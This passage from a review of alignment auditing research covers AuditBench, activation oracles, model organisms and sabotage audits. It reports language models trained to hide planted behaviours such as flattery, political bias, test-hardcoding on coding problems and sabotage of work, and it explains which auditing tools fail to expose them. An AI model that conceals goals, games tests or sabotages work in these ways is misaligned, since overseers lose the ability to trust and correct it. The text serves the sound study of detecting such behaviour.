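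Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* explains why such experiments are small. People can play a game only once, because they then know the answer, and expert auditors are scarce and vary in skill. Anthropic therefore gave the game of Marks and colleagues to an agent, a language model that uses tools by itself over many steps. The agent found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it stuck to an early idea. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the rate to 42%. Both figures may be too high, since Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agent.

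### AuditBench

AuditBench extends the game to 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. One version flatters every user, for example, and another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour by training some models on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated it, and others on 40,000 invented documents that described the model behaving this way.

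The researchers then trained the models not to admit the behaviour, again in two ways, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. The weaker method shows the model examples of evasive answers, while the stronger one, KTO, also penalises admissions. Before this step, the models trained on documents admitted their behaviour in about 51% of tests and those trained on conversations in about 9%, according to a summary by Sheshadri and colleagues. After KTO, these rates fell to about 2% and 1%.

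The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the target model and usually had one extra tool. At the end of each investigation, it submitted ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them matched the planted behaviour. The agent investigated every target 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. The table shows some of the results.

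| Tool added to ordinary chat | Behaviour found (%) |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0 |
| User sampling, with a helper model | 53.2 |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6 |
| None | 35.5 |
| Any of these three without a helper model | 34.5–35.0 |
| Reports from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9 |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3 |

The scoring was generous. The agent had ten guesses, and every model had a planted behaviour to find, so the scoring did not penalise false alarms. The human team that wrongly flagged three harmless models would have lost no points for those mistakes here.

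### Why questioning the model worked best

The three best tools make the target write something other than an ordinary reply. In text completion, the target continues raw text without a chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message. In prefilling, the investigator writes the first words of the reply and the target continues from there. The training against admissions covered the target's replies as an assistant, so text in another format can still reveal the behaviour.

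The agent made poor use of these tools on its own, and never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. The helper model solved this by writing many varied inputs, running them all and returning the results. For instance, one of the 14 behaviours is to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and to treat everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting. When it had user sampling and a helper, the target produced messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the target treated people from different companies, and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

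This success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Text completion with a helper found 86.6% of the behaviours in document-trained models with the weaker concealment training and 82.6% in those with KTO. Its average across all the models was 58.0%, which implies about 31% for the models trained on conversations. A model trained on thousands of documents about its own behaviour will tend to reproduce them when it continues raw text, but a behaviour that arose by accident would have no such documents to reproduce.

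*AuditBench* also tested tools that read or change the target's activations. On document-trained models with weaker concealment training, five such tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with KTO, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. The hardest group was the conversation-trained models with KTO, on which no tool of any kind improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

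An auditor can also try to find hidden behaviours without searching for revealing questions. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that retrains part of a model on a small fixed dataset, after which the model can show hidden behaviours even if the auditor does not know what triggers them. It is still unclear how this method compares with other auditing methods.

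### Evidence that investigators fail to use

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an agent, by asking a language model whether each tool's output contained enough information to identify the planted behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap.

Part of the gap comes from misleading output. When steered towards honesty, the targets often claimed to have faults they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads. Petri's reports had a similar effect. Agents that read them questioned the target about a third as often as agents that only chatted. Half of the report readers used their questions to pursue ideas from the reports, such as self-preservation.

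Agents also failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. One planted behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into the code. The SAE showed active features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Similarly, the data scientists in the study by Kaur and colleagues saw the spike at age 38 but did not question it.

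Judging whether evidence fits a known answer is much easier than thinking of the answer. A tool can therefore pass the test that uses no agent and still barely help someone who has to come up with the hypothesis. SAEs helped in some cases. On one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in one of 16 runs by chatting and in eight with the SAE, whose active features included AI governance and regulation. Prefilling and text completion with a helper each succeeded in 15 runs on the same model.

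### Asking a second model about the activations

The agent found that scepticism in 14 of 16 runs with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, build the oracle from a copy of the model they want to investigate. They run the target on a text, record a list of activations v and write a question for the oracle, such as whether the text is positive. The question contains a placeholder token. When the oracle processes it, the program changes the oracle's own activations h at that position:

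new h = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h, so the formula rescales v to the same length before adding it to h. If h is (3, 4), its length is 5. If v is (0, 2), the program adds (0, 5), and the oracle continues with (3, 9).

The oracle learns from about a million examples. In some, it answers questions about instructions that the target received. In others, it answers yes-or-no questions about a text or gives the words just before or after the recorded position. None of the training activations come from models with planted behaviours, so the oracle must generalise beyond its training data to find one.

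In one test, 20 models had each learned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used activations. On models that secretly followed coded instructions, the oracle was right 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best such method. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues acknowledge that the oracle often guesses wrong and answers even when it has little evidence.

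Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, asked whether an auditor can tell an oracle's correct answers from its incorrect ones. Their four oracles named the secret word in 17% to 65% of cases. The oracles' stated confidence did not help to identify the correct answers. One oracle reported 100% confidence in both a correct and an incorrect answer, and its average confidence was higher when it was wrong. In the experiment with shifted heatmaps, people's ratings of their own understanding were similarly unreliable.

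Repeating the question worked better. In the same two cases, 75% of 20 sampled answers agreed on the correct word and 10% on the incorrect one. Accuracy also rose, more than doubling in some cases, when the oracle chose from a list of the 20 possible words, but an auditor looking for an unknown behaviour will seldom have such a list.

Better training has so far brought limited progress. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce invented and vague answers. They report large improvements in ease of use but only marginal ones in ability. A related tool, the natural language autoencoder, describes an activation in free text without needing a question. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found that all their measures improved early in training, but long training could make the tool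 worse at some auditing tasks.

### Same behaviour, different training

Auditing games rest on the assumption that a tool which finds planted behaviours will also find those that arise in ordinary training. Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the results depend on how the behaviour is planted. They gave small language models one of three harmless habits: believing false claims about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or mentioning submarines in military discussions. They planted each habit with seven training methods, and adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often.

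The tools' success still varied widely. Activation oracles identified the habit 41.1% of the time on average, but only 10.8% when the researchers had worked it into the model's original training instead of adding it afterwards. The oracles' success fell to 16.3% in another experiment, where a fresh model learned the habit by imitating the answers of a model that already had it. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the texts normally used for planting have an unnatural style that leaves a trace in the activations, and that a model does not pick up this trace when it learns from ordinary-looking answers.

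Repeating the training with the examples in a different order made little difference to the results, so chance is an unlikely explanation, although this check covered only one habit. The models were also small, with about a billion parameters. Most of the best results required comparing the model with its version from before the habit was planted, and auditors of a commercial model may not have that earlier version.

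Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) propose in *How to Train Your Model Organism* that a model with a planted behaviour should also keep its general abilities and write naturally. Training for a single behaviour can damage both. They checked 19 of the models from Szablewski and colleagues with the logit lens, which translates a network's internal activations into the words they would produce as output. The lens revealed more about the planted behaviour in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76).

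The two studies judged realism differently, which may be why this result seems to conflict with the earlier one, in which more realistic training made habits harder to find. Szablewski and colleagues judged it by how the behaviour got into the model, while Wang, Bau and Wallace judged it by how much the model still resembled the original. The clearest results also came from different tools, oracles in one study and the logit lens in the other.

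Wang, Bau and Wallace planted three medical biases in an 8-billion-parameter model. One made it favour diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, another made it favour aggressive treatment for young patients, and the third made it favour low doses for Asian patients. An AI auditor investigated 163 versions of the model. For the racial bias, a refined form of the logit lens revealed a larger number of relevant words in models with better medical knowledge (correlation 0.49). For the gender bias, it revealed fewer in models that were better at chat (−0.40). Planted behaviour is therefore not consistently easier or harder to find in models that keep their abilities. These correlations do not establish that damage to a model's abilities changes what the tools reveal.

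### Explaining behaviour that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, look for odd behaviour in ordinary models instead of planting it, and test its causes by editing the prompt. In one case, the language model Gemma 3 27B explained code that called randomNum(10, 2). In 26 of 30 answers, it gave the range of returned numbers as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only one of 30 answers.

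A good explanation of the mistake should help someone predict the effect of this edit. The researchers tested this through counterfactual simulation, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the participant. They gave Opus the original conversation and an edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. The correct answer was yes if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and no if it had changed it by at most 15. Opus worked either from the conversation alone or with up to five uses of an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or an SAE.

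None of the three tools improved the predictor's predictions for either target model. The result was the same with predictors from OpenAI and Google, and after another Claude model spent a night optimising the instructions for each tool. A weak investigator is therefore less likely to explain the tools' failure to help here than in AuditBench, which relied on a small model.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues argue convincingly that the results differ from those of auditing games because the cause of a natural mistake is usually in the prompt, where Opus can already read it. A planted secret stands out in the activations because nothing in the prompt accounts for it. The tools' output almost always mentioned both the edited detail and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. When an edit did change the behaviour, the autoencoder's descriptions stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

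The experiment covers only causes that an edit to the prompt can reveal, and an auditor could find those by making the edit. The tools would be more valuable where no such check exists, such as finding out whether a model behaved well because it had recognised a test without saying so. Opus also could not use the tools to change activations, because that would be close to running the experiment it had to predict. The negative result is a reason to doubt the tools in cases where editing the prompt cannot reveal the cause, but it does not prove that they fail there.

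### What AI investigators leave unmeasured

With AI agents as investigators, researchers can compare tools thousands of times from the same starting point, which no group of people could do. But the resulting rankings may overrate or underrate how much a tool would help a person. Anthropic notes that its agents sometimes struggle where people would not, for example in keeping track of a long investigation. Agents can also read lists of features that would exhaust a human reader.

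A person and an agent together can also do better than an agent alone. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless ones. An auditing agent produced about 2,100 conversations with the models, but its summaries and average scores exposed only one saboteur. A researcher who read the most suspicious conversations classified all five models correctly within two hours. The conversations contained evidence against the other two saboteurs, but the agent lost it when summarising them. This was a single game with one experienced auditor, and the saboteurs had not learned to hide.

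The value of an explanation also depends on its reader. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour and gave the explanations to other language models, which had to predict the effects of edits. The explanations helped weak models but misled strong ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong. These results do not show how the same explanations would affect a person.

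Naming a planted behaviour in one of ten guesses is also weak evidence of understanding. One could instead ask people to predict how the model that praises Anthropic researchers will answer new messages. Some would first read an AI investigator's report on that model, some would read a report on another model as a placebo, and the rest would read no report. The messages should include the same weak research proposal from an Anthropic employee and from someone at another company. A reader who had learned only that the model is too positive would expect it to praise both proposals, while one who understood the behaviour would expect praise only for the Anthropic employee's.
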